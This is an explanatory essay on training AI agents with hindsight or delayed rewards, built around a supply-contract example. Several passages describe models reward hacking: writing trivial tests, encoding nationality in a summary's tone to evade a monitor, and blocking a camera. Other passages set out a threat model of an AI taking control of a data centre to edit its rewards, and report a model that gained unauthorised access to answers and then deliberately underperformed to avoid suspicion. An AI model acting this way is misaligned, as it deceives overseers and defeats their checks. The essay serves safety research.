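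The cap matters when the policy has moved the other way. If training on the score of 8 had raised the probability of signing to 0.8, the ratio would be 1.6 and the full correction would be −31.2, which the cap limits to −19.5. The cap therefore weakens the correction when the immediate score has made a harmful choice more common, although a buyer who signs more cheap contracts will also receive more verdicts on them.

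The correction must also be applied to the right action, and the formula doesn't make clear whether it is. In a test on language-model answers, Raj added each late residual to the advantage of whichever answer was being processed when the verdict arrived, and that answer was to a different prompt. In the buyer's case, this would penalize that day's freight order for the shortage. A working version would have to bring the old contract back into the training data and apply the −7.8 to it.

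### What the theorem requires

Raj proves that, under certain conditions, the expected total correction is (1 − η) times what it would have been if every verdict had arrived at once. The shortfall η is

η = 1 − g × Σ w(Δ) × P(Δ), for Δ from 0 to D

P(Δ) is the probability that a verdict comes exactly Δ updates late, and D is the maximum delay. If 90% of verdicts come 25 updates late and the rest miss the deadline, η is 1 − 0.9 × 0.975, or about 0.12. The cheap contract's average residual is −10, so its average correction is −8.8. The contract then appears to be worth −0.8 instead of −2.

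Even if every verdict arrives after 25 updates, the age weight leaves η at about 0.025. Making the correction exact requires a gain of 1/0.975, which cancels the age weight.

Harm that surfaces after the maximum delay is not counted. The proof also assumes that a verdict's delay is independent of its content, but bad news may well take longer to arrive. Suppose 20% of verdicts arrive after the maximum delay and all of these report shortages. If we ignore the age weight, η is 0.2 and the theorem predicts an average correction of −8. But the buyer learns of only 30 shortages per 100 contracts, so the actual average correction is −6 and the cheap contract appears to be worth 2.

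The theorem also requires the capped ratio to average 1 for each action. Because the ratio can't exceed 1, it can average 1 only if it always equals 1, so no action can have become less probable. Since probabilities add up to one, the exact result applies to a late verdict only if the policy hasn't changed at all. In the example where the probability of signing fell to 0.2, the average over both contracts is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. Raj acknowledges this shortfall and shows that it grows with the distance between the two policies.

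### Results in a three-state problem

Raj tested the method on an artificial problem with three states and two actions, where the best policy is known. Bias, measured as the distance between the trained policy and the best one, fell from 0.045 to 0.0009, a 47.9-fold reduction. Waiting for every verdict reduced bias 27.1-fold and took 26 times as long.

Surprisingly, a late correction beat waiting for the full information. The age weight accounts for the whole difference, since without it the correction scored 27.1, the same as waiting. The confidence intervals overlap widely, at 21 to 151 for the correction and 20 to 99 for waiting, so the extra gain may be noise. The improvement also shrank in larger problems, averaging 17.9-fold across five versions of the three-state problem and 4.65-fold with 20 states and eight actions.

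The importance ratio was held at 1 in all these tests, so they do not show how well the method handles an agent that has changed. In the test on 500 language-model answers, which also used a fixed policy, the method cut the error by a factor of 1.38 when every verdict was five steps late. With random delays, the factors were 0.96 and 1.02, or almost no change. Raj has not reported a full training run showing that a language model behaves better with these corrections, and names this as the next step.

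### Predicting the verdict

A trainer can also use old verdicts to build a predictor that scores new actions without the wait. López and Cruz (2026), in *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, use hindsight only in training. Their simulated robots receive observations that are several steps old. After each episode, the training process uses the logged state at the time of each action to train the critics, the networks that estimate how good an action is. The policy still receives only the delayed observations, and the critics are not needed once training ends. The method had the best overall score in four of eight environments but struggled with delays of 16 steps. The rewards arrive on time, so the study doesn't test late verdicts directly.

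When an outcome arrives late, researchers usually use a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for the final result, as cholesterol does for heart disease. A surrogate index combines several early measurements into one prediction of that result. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) explains that the index gives a treatment's correct long-term effect if the treatment affects the outcome only through those measurements and the measurements' effect on the outcome can be identified.

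Spotify has tested such predictions on a large scale. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023), the system ranked podcasts by the probability of a first listen multiplied by the number of days the person would probably listen over the next 60. The comparison group got the podcast with the highest probability of a first listen. Among users whose recommendation could depend on the ranking method, the long-term version led to fewer first listens but 81% more minutes spent listening to the recommended show over 60 days.

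But a new podcast has no 60-day record. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) used older shows to learn how the first days of listening relate to the full 60, then updated their estimate for each new show as the days passed. In a two-month trial, this raised 60-day listening per recommendation of a recent show by over 50%, compared with a system that waited for complete records. Across all shows, the gain in minutes was just over 10%. Spotify later used the method for all its users.

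In simulations, whether a listener returned the next day was a poor substitute for the 60-day result. Zhang and colleagues also found that, without what it had learned from older shows, their method did about as badly as waiting for that result. A company would therefore need many completed contracts before it could predict shortages this way. The trials measured listening, which is easier to track than harm.

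### When the agent moves the surrogate alone

*Evaluating for the long term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. One expert described how a surrogate can stop predicting the long-term outcome. Past experiments might show that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the platform then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 rises, but there is no longer reason to expect a rise on day 60.

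A buyer could learn a similar trick. Suppose that in past seasons only 10% of contracts led to a shortage when the first delivery came on time, and the trainer uses this rate to score new contracts early. The agent then discovers that any supplier can deliver a tiny first order on time, so it starts every contract with one. The cheap contract's predicted return becomes 8 − 0.1 × 20 = 6, compared with 3 for the secure one. But the cheap contract still has a 50% risk of shortage, so its actual return is still −2. The predictor was accurate on the old data, but an on-time first delivery stopped being a sign of low risk once the agent began placing tiny first orders.

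Early results can also have the wrong sign without any such trick. Facebook removed some of its quality filters for a random group of users. Removing the filters against clickbait and low-quality advertising pages had the largest effect. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

Sigerson and colleagues report that such reversals are rare. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 experiments. This is good evidence for using early measurements to judge ordinary product changes, but two months would have been too short to measure some slower effects. Platforms also tend to stop experiments that look bad early, so they have less data on harmful changes. The experiments mostly tested changes that people had proposed, whereas an agent that trains on a surrogate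 searches for anything that raises it, including changes that look good early but turn out badly later.

Predictors therefore need regular checks against actual outcomes. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, predictions from ordinary user records were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Sigerson and colleagues recommend learning surrogates from randomised experiments where possible, and running at least a few long experiments to test those surrogates. A company could train its buyer on predicted shortages, follow a random sample of contracts to the end, and update the predictor when predicted and actual shortages differ.

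## When does a hindsight judge blame the wrong action?

A company can check a predictor against the outcomes of many contracts, but the outcome of one contract is much weaker evidence about whether signing it was sensible. In the original example, half of the cheap contracts and a tenth of the secure ones lead to a shortage. Suppose a buyer signs 100 of each, and the evaluator praises every contract that avoids a shortage and blames the rest. It then praises 50 cheap contracts and blames 10 secure ones, so 60 of its 200 verdicts on the buyer's decisions are wrong, even though it got every outcome right.

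The accuracy check in Hong and colleagues' household experiments couldn't detect this kind of mistake, because an evaluator that judged decisions only by their results would have passed the check.

### When averaging helps

Over many seasons, the average returns approach −2 for the cheap contract and 3 for the secure one. Over only a few seasons, luck can easily make the cheap contract look better.

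| Seasons of each contract | Chance that the cheap contract has the higher average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 20 | 2% |

A training run with thousands of simulated seasons can average out this noise, but a company that has tried each contract five times still has about a one-in-eight chance of preferring the wrong one.

More seasons don't help if the scores are biased. Suppose shortages are so vivid that the evaluator counts each one as a loss of 60 instead of 20. The secure contract then averages 5 − 0.1 × 60 = −1 instead of 3. If the agent can also decline to sign any contract, for a return of 0, it will learn to decline, and extra data will only make its estimate of −1 more precise.

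An evaluator that reviews only failures can undervalue the safer action. If the trainer discards every season without a shortage, the cheap contract averages −12 and the secure one −15. The secure contract looks worse because the trainer has discarded the seasons that show its main advantage, which is that it rarely fails.

Averaging also requires the evaluator to give old and new cases similar weight. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found a strong recency bias in language models that learned from repeated choices. A model that reacts mainly to the latest shortage benefits little from a long record.

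### Hindsight bias and outcome bias in people

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). *Hindsight bias*, an article on GreaterWrong, describes one of the tasks, in which five groups of students read about a conflict between Britain and the Gurkhas in 1814. Four groups each learned of a different supposed outcome, and the fifth learned of none. All five groups then estimated how likely they would have thought each outcome was.

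Fischhoff found that people gave an outcome a higher probability after reading that it had happened, whether or not the report was true. They also changed which details in the account they considered relevant. An evaluator with the same bias might treat a minor remark about a supplier as an obvious warning only because a shortage followed.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the finding, with 890 participants, and two failed attempts.

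An evaluator can learn from an outcome without being biased. Suppose it thinks a supplier is equally likely to be one that fails in 10% of seasons or one that fails in 50%. After one shortage, the probability that the supplier is the less reliable kind rises to 83%, and the evaluator should use that figure when it considers the next contract. But it would be a mistake to blame the buyer for not knowing this when signing the last contract. Fischhoff's later chapter *Hindsight bias* gives the example of the attack on Pearl Harbor, after which people blamed the naval commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise.

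Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result, even when the evaluator knows everything the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which students rated medical decisions and gambles. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker, but still rated the thinking as better when the result was good.

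The first of these studies had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found that ratings after good and bad results differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even people who said that outcomes shouldn't count showed the bias.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, included a similar question about a doctor who decides to operate on a heart patient. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision 1.66 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. In a later wave, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04, even though the successful operation had the worse expected result. The operation in *Outcome bias - success* adds five years of life expectancy and kills 8% of patients, while the one in *Outcome bias - failure* adds ten years and kills 2%.

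### The same biases in language models

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether language models give bad advice after an unlucky result. Each of 256 invented tasks had two tools, one that had succeeded in 80–93% of past runs and one that had succeeded in 50–70%. A model read about an earlier run and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then received the lesson, the earlier run's result and both tools' full records, and chose a tool for the next run.

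When the better tool had failed by chance, the 11 models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson from that failure. When an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, they chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time. The record was the same in both cases, and one more failure was never enough to make the worse tool the better choice.

Some of these choices are defensible, because a recent failure could mean that a tool is currently broken. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points when the record included a statement that failures were independent, compared with 18 when it didn't. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after a chance failure, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

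Lessons from lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, the models chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% without it. Lessons from failures may therefore be the greater risk for an agent that learns from its own notes. However, the study tested written lessons, and numerical scores could have a different effect.

Other work suggests that models are prone to these biases. Nakayashiki reports that Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated a study of legal responsibility with language models and found much larger hindsight effects than in people. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that models' clinical judgements shifted when they saw a patient's complete timeline.

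Lucky successes mislead an evaluator that sees only the result. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) uses the term "fallacy oversight" for a judge's tendency to ignore faulty reasoning when the final answer is right. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured a related problem at a simulated customer-support desk. For example, an agent might refund the correct amount without first checking that the customer was eligible.

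A 14-billion-parameter model that read only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with such hidden faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the faultless versions of the same runs just as often. When it saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of 100 faultless runs. It was much worse at spotting promises the agent invented in its reply.

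### Comparing the result with a prediction

When a well-founded choice and a lucky guess both succeed, training methods that use only outcomes give them the same reward and so the same update. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, call this the hindsight trap. Their method also uses a prediction the agent makes after choosing an action but before learning the result.

The trainer prompts the model to predict whether its action will succeed, and the model outputs yes, no or unsure. If it predicts yes and the action fails, or predicts no and the action succeeds, the trainer multiplies the loss for that action by 1 + α (usually 2). Correct predictions and "unsure" leave the loss unchanged.

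The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model, using the α that gave the lowest rate of overconfident failures on each task. This rate is how often the model failed when it had predicted success.

| Result (%) | Original method | Extra weight at random | Extra weight on failures | Prospective Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, average accuracy | 63.0 | 65.4 | 65.1 | 65.7 |
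| Science questions, overconfident failures | 34.2 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 20.9 |
| Tool use, average accuracy | 57.7 | 58.2 | 58.1 | 58.2 |
| Tool use, overconfident failures | 40.7 | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.6 |

The model became better at predicting its own failures. Its accuracy also rose, but adding the same weight to random examples achieved nearly all of that gain. Adding the method to GRPO raised the average score by 7.2 points in a tutoring task with a simulated user, but Zhang and colleagues did not run the random comparison there. With α = 2 in that task, the model drifted towards always predicting failure, which prevents overconfidence but does not improve its judgement.

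The method can reward luck rather than discount it. Suppose each season without a shortage earns +1 and each season with one earns −1. The secure contract then averages 0.8 and the cheap one 0. Suppose also that the buyer expects every secure contract to succeed and every cheap one to fail. With α = 1, the cheap contract's lucky successes count double, which raises its average to 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.5. The secure contract's unlucky failures also count double, which lowers its average to 0.9 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. The gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2. If the buyer had answered "unsure" about the cheap contract, the gap would have been 0.7.

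Zhang and colleagues separate pure chance from uncertainty that the evaluator's extra information could have removed, and argue that the second is worth learning from. But a single surprise can come from either. A trainer who wants to judge decisions fairly could instead have the evaluator assess whether the recorded prediction was reasonable given what the agent knew.

### Blaming whatever came before the harm

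A hindsight judge can blame the wrong action, even with a large and complete record, when something else influenced both the action and the harm. This is called confounding. Suppose a buyer places backup orders mainly when a supplier gives early warning of trouble. The table shows invented results for 100 seasons.

| Seasons with a shortage | Backup order | No backup order |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 15 of 30 (50%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
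| No warning | 0 of 10 (0%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| All seasons | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 13 of 60 (21.7%) |

Shortages are less common in seasons with backup orders than in seasons without them, whether or not there was a warning, but they are more common overall. An evaluator that looks only at what came before each shortage would therefore penalise backup orders. With data from 10,000 seasons of the same kind, it would reach the same wrong answer with more confidence.

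If the log includes the warnings, the evaluator can compare seasons with warnings to each other, and do the same for seasons without them. If the warnings are missing from the log, as the buyer's private tip was in an earlier example, the trainer has to intervene, perhaps by cancelling randomly chosen backup orders and comparing the results.

### Removing an item to see whether it mattered

*Hindsight Memory-PRM* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an agent that keeps notes on long conversations. At each turn, the agent can write a new note, add to an old one or do nothing. A note's value becomes clear only later, when another model uses the notes to answer questions.

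The simplest approach, observational attribution, credits notes that the answering model retrieved and cited in a correct answer. But the model may cite a note it didn't need. Jia and colleagues therefore delete the cited note and have the model answer again. A note gets 0.3 if the model retrieved it for a correct answer, 0.6 if the model also cited it, and 1 if deleting it makes the answer wrong. If deleting a note turns a wrong answer into a correct one, that note gets −1.

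| Training signal | LoCoMo accuracy (%) | LongMemEval accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 63.4 | 66.0 |
| Observational attribution | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| With deletion tests | 77.5 | 79.0 |

LoCoMo and LongMemEval both test memory of long conversations. On LoCoMo, the deletion tests added 7.3 points, several times the variation between training runs. When Jia and colleagues shuffled the deletion results, accuracy was only 70.5%, so the gain depends on crediting the right notes. LoCoMo's test set contains only five conversations, but the similar gain on LongMemEval's 400 questions makes a fluke unlikely.

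Deletion tests can also miss real causes. In 32% of cases, removing a note left the answer unchanged, usually because another note contained similar information. That is why a cited note keeps its 0.6. The same problem arises when assigning blame. If two bad contracts would each have caused the shortage alone, removing either one would not prevent it, so both look harmless.

The tests are cheap only because Jia and colleagues wrote questions that depend on a single passage. Removing that passage made the answer wrong 98.7% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the benchmark's own questions. They calculate that detecting the smaller effect would take about 340 repetitions per note. Even with the single-passage questions, the three LoCoMo training runs needed 1.6 million model calls, which cost about $1,100.

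Deleting a note also isn't quite the same as changing the decision to write it, because an agent that hadn't written the note might have written something else later. To check, Jia and colleagues replayed 300 decisions and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the credit they assigned and the measured effects (1 would be perfect agreement).

### What the remedies cost

Repeated runs average out luck, but halving the difference between two contracts roughly quadruples the number of seasons needed to detect it. Repetition also does not correct confounding or any consistent bias in the evaluator.

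A simulator can deal with confounding by starting both choices from the same situation. But one run of each choice isn't enough, because the cheap contract would still come out ahead 55% of the time if chance events in the two runs were independent. Testing one alternative at each of 30 steps, with 20 runs per choice, takes 1,200 partial runs. The simulator may also leave out the harm in question.

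A remedy that needs fewer resources is to hide the outcome from the judge. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing evaluators, a language model judges each step using only the information the agent had at the time. This rules out outcome bias, but instructions alone may not. In Nakayashiki's study, telling models to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced choices of the worse tool only from 11.6% to 7.5%. Giving them the same instruction after successes and failures, and letting them say that nothing needed to change, reduced those choices to 3.1%.

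Hiding the outcome also gives up the main benefit of re-scoring, because the evaluator can't learn about harms that nobody expected. It also shields an agent from blame when it should have investigated. Suppose the buyer can read a delivery record, at a cost of 1, that shows whether the cheap contract will lead to a shortage. A buyer who checks can take the cheap contract when it is safe and the secure one otherwise, for an average return of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 4.5, compared with 3 for always signing the secure contract. But if the buyer never opens the record, an evaluator limited to what the buyer had read has no evidence of the danger. It may score the cheap contract at 8, and training would then discourage checking, even if the agent never tries to deceive anyone.

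In theories of human blame, this case depends on what the person should have found out. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a theory in which blame for unintended harm depends on whether the person had a duty to prevent it and was able to. An evaluator could apply the same test if it saw the records the buyer could have opened and the cost of opening them, but not the outcome. Someone would still have to decide which checks a careful buyer should make. Past shortages can help because they show which records would have given a warning. The trainer can then require those checks in future seasons without penalising buyers who had no reason to make them before.

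## Does scoring by later outcomes encourage agents to manipulate them?

A buyer can mislead an evaluator unintentionally by never opening a delivery record. It can also do so by changing what the record will later contain. Suppose the supplier offers, at a cost of 1, an extra clause under which it logs nine out of ten shortages as rescheduled deliveries. The evaluator later reads the log and treats it as accurate.

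| | Immediate score | Average retrospective score | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap contract | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| Cheap contract with the clause | 7 | 6 | −3 |
| Secure contract | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Secure contract with the clause | 4 | 3.8 | 2 |

Under immediate scoring, the buyer has no reason to pay for the clause, because nobody will use the log to judge the decision. Under retrospective scoring, the cheap contract with the clause gets the best score. The company then loses an average of 3, compared with 2 under immediate scoring. This contract scores best whenever the clause hides more than 62.5% of shortages.

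### Rewards that people edit later

In 2022, the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a post arguing that the easiest path to very powerful AI probably leads to an AI takeover. In the discussion below it, one side expected developers to reward a model immediately with a best guess, then keep correcting that reward as they learned more, even long after the event. This would train the model to plan further ahead without slowing training down, and would let developers punish misconduct they discovered late. People do something similar when they think worse of an old decision after learning that it went badly.

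The same side thought this natural practice was dangerous because training would favour actions whose reward is high after the last edit, however late that comes. If a model could use a series of low-reward actions to take control of the data centre and edit its own rewards, this kind of training would favour doing so.

The other side replied that this assumes the model values reward for its own sake. A model might instead have learned to value something that usually earned reward, such as not hurting people, and would then have no reason to change the record. The first side answered that the model only needs to value something that depends on reward, such as having more copies of itself or achieving a long-term goal that requires it to keep running. The other side accepted that late edits would make models care more about the distant future, but not that the resulting goal would be dangerous,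 since it might be a long-term version of making people smile.

This reply is a reasonable objection to the takeover scenario, but it doesn't apply to the supplier's clause. A buyer with no concept of reward will still learn to choose the clause if it has tried the clause a few times and scored well. Seizing a data centre is also very hard to discover by trial and error, whereas an agent can easily write a slightly too reassuring report, get a slightly better score and go further next time.

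### Scoring each step by a forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to train agents for long tasks without giving them this incentive. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. A MONA agent learns to choose the action a in state s that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help or hurt later. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards from later steps don't count, as if γ were 0. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

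If the overseer knows the odds in the contract example, the approval is −10 for the cheap contract and −2 for the secure one, so the totals are −2 and 3. Adding the clause to the cheap contract lowers its total to −3, because the clause costs 1 and doesn't prevent any shortages. The supplier's later log entries don't affect any of these numbers. Approval is a form of reward shaping, but the agent never recovers the penalty, because the offsetting reward would come at a later step.

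Farquhar and colleagues explain the difference using control incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could earn more by controlling it directly. They prove that an ordinary agent has such an incentive for its present and future states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only for its present state, reward and approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but not by preparing to mislead the overseer later.

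The theorem is about what training rewards, not about how the trained agent thinks. Critics of one-step training had already pointed out that an agent may plan far ahead to work out which action will win approval. They also showed that any approval function M corresponds to an ordinary reward function with the same best policy:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. In the contract example, with γ = 1, the total for signing the cheap contract is −2 and the value of the next state is −10. R is therefore −2 + 10 = 8, which is the original immediate reward. The same calculation for the secure contract gives 3 + 2 = 5.

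One-step training and ordinary training favour the same choices if the overseer forecasts perfectly, but they differ when the evaluation contains mistakes. Defenders of approval argue that a small mistake in a reward can make a catastrophic plan the best one, because the agent will search for any route to the overrated result. With approval, the overseer would have to endorse each step of that route. Critics doubt that this protects much, since an overseer good enough to train a very capable agent would have to predict the results of its plans anyway.

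### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings where an agent can gain by cheating over several steps. In each setting, both methods used the same rewards at each step, but only ordinary training counted later rewards toward earlier actions.

In the first setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests were rewarded for being correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The agent trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on independent tests. Both agents tried the trick during training, so MONA's advantage wasn't just due to its agent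 never finding it.

In the second, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent stopped triggering the monitor but scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality in an application greatly reduced the ordinary agent's accuracy but had no effect on the MONA agent's.

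The loan test is good evidence that ordinary training can produce hidden signals, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused them. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still hid the information.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent is supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then push both into the hole, for twice the reward, but the MONA agent did not. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's forecasts, the one-step agent did worse. A somewhat longer planning horizon restored good performance without leading the agent to obstruct the camera.

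### When approval depends on the outcome

Hindsight re-scoring shares one of MONA's two parts. Hong and colleagues, like Luo, use a loss that trains each action on its own score without adding up later rewards. But that score depends on what happened after the action, and MONA requires approval that doesn't depend on later outcomes.

Critics of one-step training had considered this combination, in which the overseer watches the whole run and then approves or disapproves of each action. They noted that if a series of actions misleads the overseer into admiring the final result, the overseer will approve of every one of them. Training then reinforces the manipulation, much as ordinary reinforcement learning would.

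Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan setting by replacing the overseer's forecast with an actual result. A frozen copy of the model read the agent's summary and made the loan decision, and the quality of that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent still optimised only one step, but it learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model used that information in its decisions.

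So removing later rewards from the loss isn't enough to prevent manipulation if the score brings their effects back in. Freezing the evaluator, as Hong and colleagues do, isn't enough either, because an agent can still influence a frozen model through its inputs. However, this is one experiment in a setting designed to reward cheating, and the outcome was a short continuation written by another model rather than months of real events. A robot has far less opportunity to cheat when a simulator reports whether each object is in the cupboard.

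Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The right-hand column shows how an agent might exploit each one.

| Source of approval | Opening for the agent |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Mistakes in the prediction |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Mistakes in the prediction, including about what the agent will do |
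| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | Forecasters who notice a trick, expect it to work and don't report it |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | Nudging the overseer into completing a trick |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any trick that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | Any trick that works in ordinary reinforcement learning |

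An evaluator that re-scores a supply contract from the company's log is close to the case in the table's last row. A retrospective penalty applies only to harm that the evaluator finds, so it discourages both causing harm and leaving evidence of it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the most resistant bacteria alive.

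### When is a simulated outcome out of reach?

RLHS rates advice after simulating its result, so its ratings fall between a forecast and a real outcome. It most resembles the fourth row, because a simulated customer acts on the advice before rating it.

According to Farquhar and colleagues, a simulator removes the incentive to exploit anything in the real world that the simulator doesn't model. If the evaluator simulates the season from the contract's terms and independent data on the supplier, the buyer gains nothing from the clause, because the simulated shortage still costs 20 whatever the supplier would have written in the real log.

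This protection depends on what goes into the simulator. If the simulation starts from the company's delivery log, a buyer who has corrupted that log can make a bad supplier look reliable. If it includes a manager who reads the buyer's reports and decides whether to order backup stock, the buyer can influence the result through those reports, as the loan agent did through its summaries. The protection holds only if the agent can affect the outcome solely through the action under review, and not through the simulator's data, its code or a model inside it that can be persuaded. Even then, the agent can learn to choose actions that score better in the simulator than they would in reality.

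Farquhar and colleagues accept that RLHS addresses sycophancy, which takes only one step, but argue that using forecasts and dealing with one-step cheating by other means would be safer for future superhuman systems. MONA can't prevent sycophancy, because a flattering answer can win approval immediately. The two sets of results are compatible, since hindsight helped when an assistant could mislead a customer about a fact available to the simulator, and failed when the agent could pass a hidden signal to the model that produced the outcome.

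### What the overseer has to foresee

MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn from consequences that the overseer failed to predict. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and realized how good it was only after the game. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it.

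The scores also miss harm that the overseer doesn't foresee. If the overseer doesn't know that cheap suppliers fail more often, the cheap contract scores 8 and the other scores 5, and the agent keeps signing the cheap one no matter how many shortages follow. Hindsight re-scoring is meant to correct this mistake.

A company could use past shortages to improve the overseer's forecasts for future contracts without changing the scores of past contracts. A buyer that hid a shortage would then get no credit for it, although the false record could still make later forecasts worse. The company would also learn more slowly, because each surprise would affect only later decisions.

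In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve monitoring first, and to consider MONA where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable. They didn't recommend it for the systems of the time.

Independent evidence on MONA is still limited. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reanalysed the original team's released results for neural-network agents in the grid setting. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. These figures confirm the published difference but don't come from a new full-scale training run.

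The new part of the study replaces the perfect forecasts with learned ones, which are closer to what a real overseer could provide. Two classifiers predict whether the agent will do the task properly and whether it will cheat, and the approval is the difference between their predictions. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that has barely learned to push a block is unlikely to have learned to obstruct the camera first, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned forecasts are safe. Heath also attributes the poor performance to too little training.

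### Do models learn to seek reward?

The 2022 dispute was partly about whether training makes models care about reward, and researchers have since begun to measure this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a test or a monitor that watches the model in use.

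A model behaves the same way whether it aims to please its grader or to do what its developers intend, if the grader and developers favour the same thing. The researchers therefore trained copies of a model on invented documents in which their preferences conflict. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders prefer honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers put the claims in training documents instead of the prompt because a model might recognise a prompt as a test.

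They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
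| Documents say the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so the main change came from telling it that the grader rewards honesty. Its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well. Across 14 coding tests, the model also became more likely to side with the grader over users or developers during training, while its preferences between other authorities changed little.

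Training a model to cheat had a larger effect. After the open model gpt-oss-120b was trained on tasks that rewarded cheating, its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results weaken the reply that a model probably won't care about reward, at least for o3 without safety training. But the test can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pleases the grader to protect some other goal. The second kind of model has no reason to please a grader that can no longer affect anything it cares about. Re-scoring would extend the grader's influence, giving such a model a reason to behave well for longer, but also a reason to manipulate the evidence.

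Højmark and colleagues mention one similar case. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was preparing for a later inspection, but nothing suggests that it learned to do this from re-scoring.

The o3 result may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, reports a failed attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, so the project suggests that this kind of training doesn't always make a model more reward-seeking. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for the comparison to explain why their results differ.

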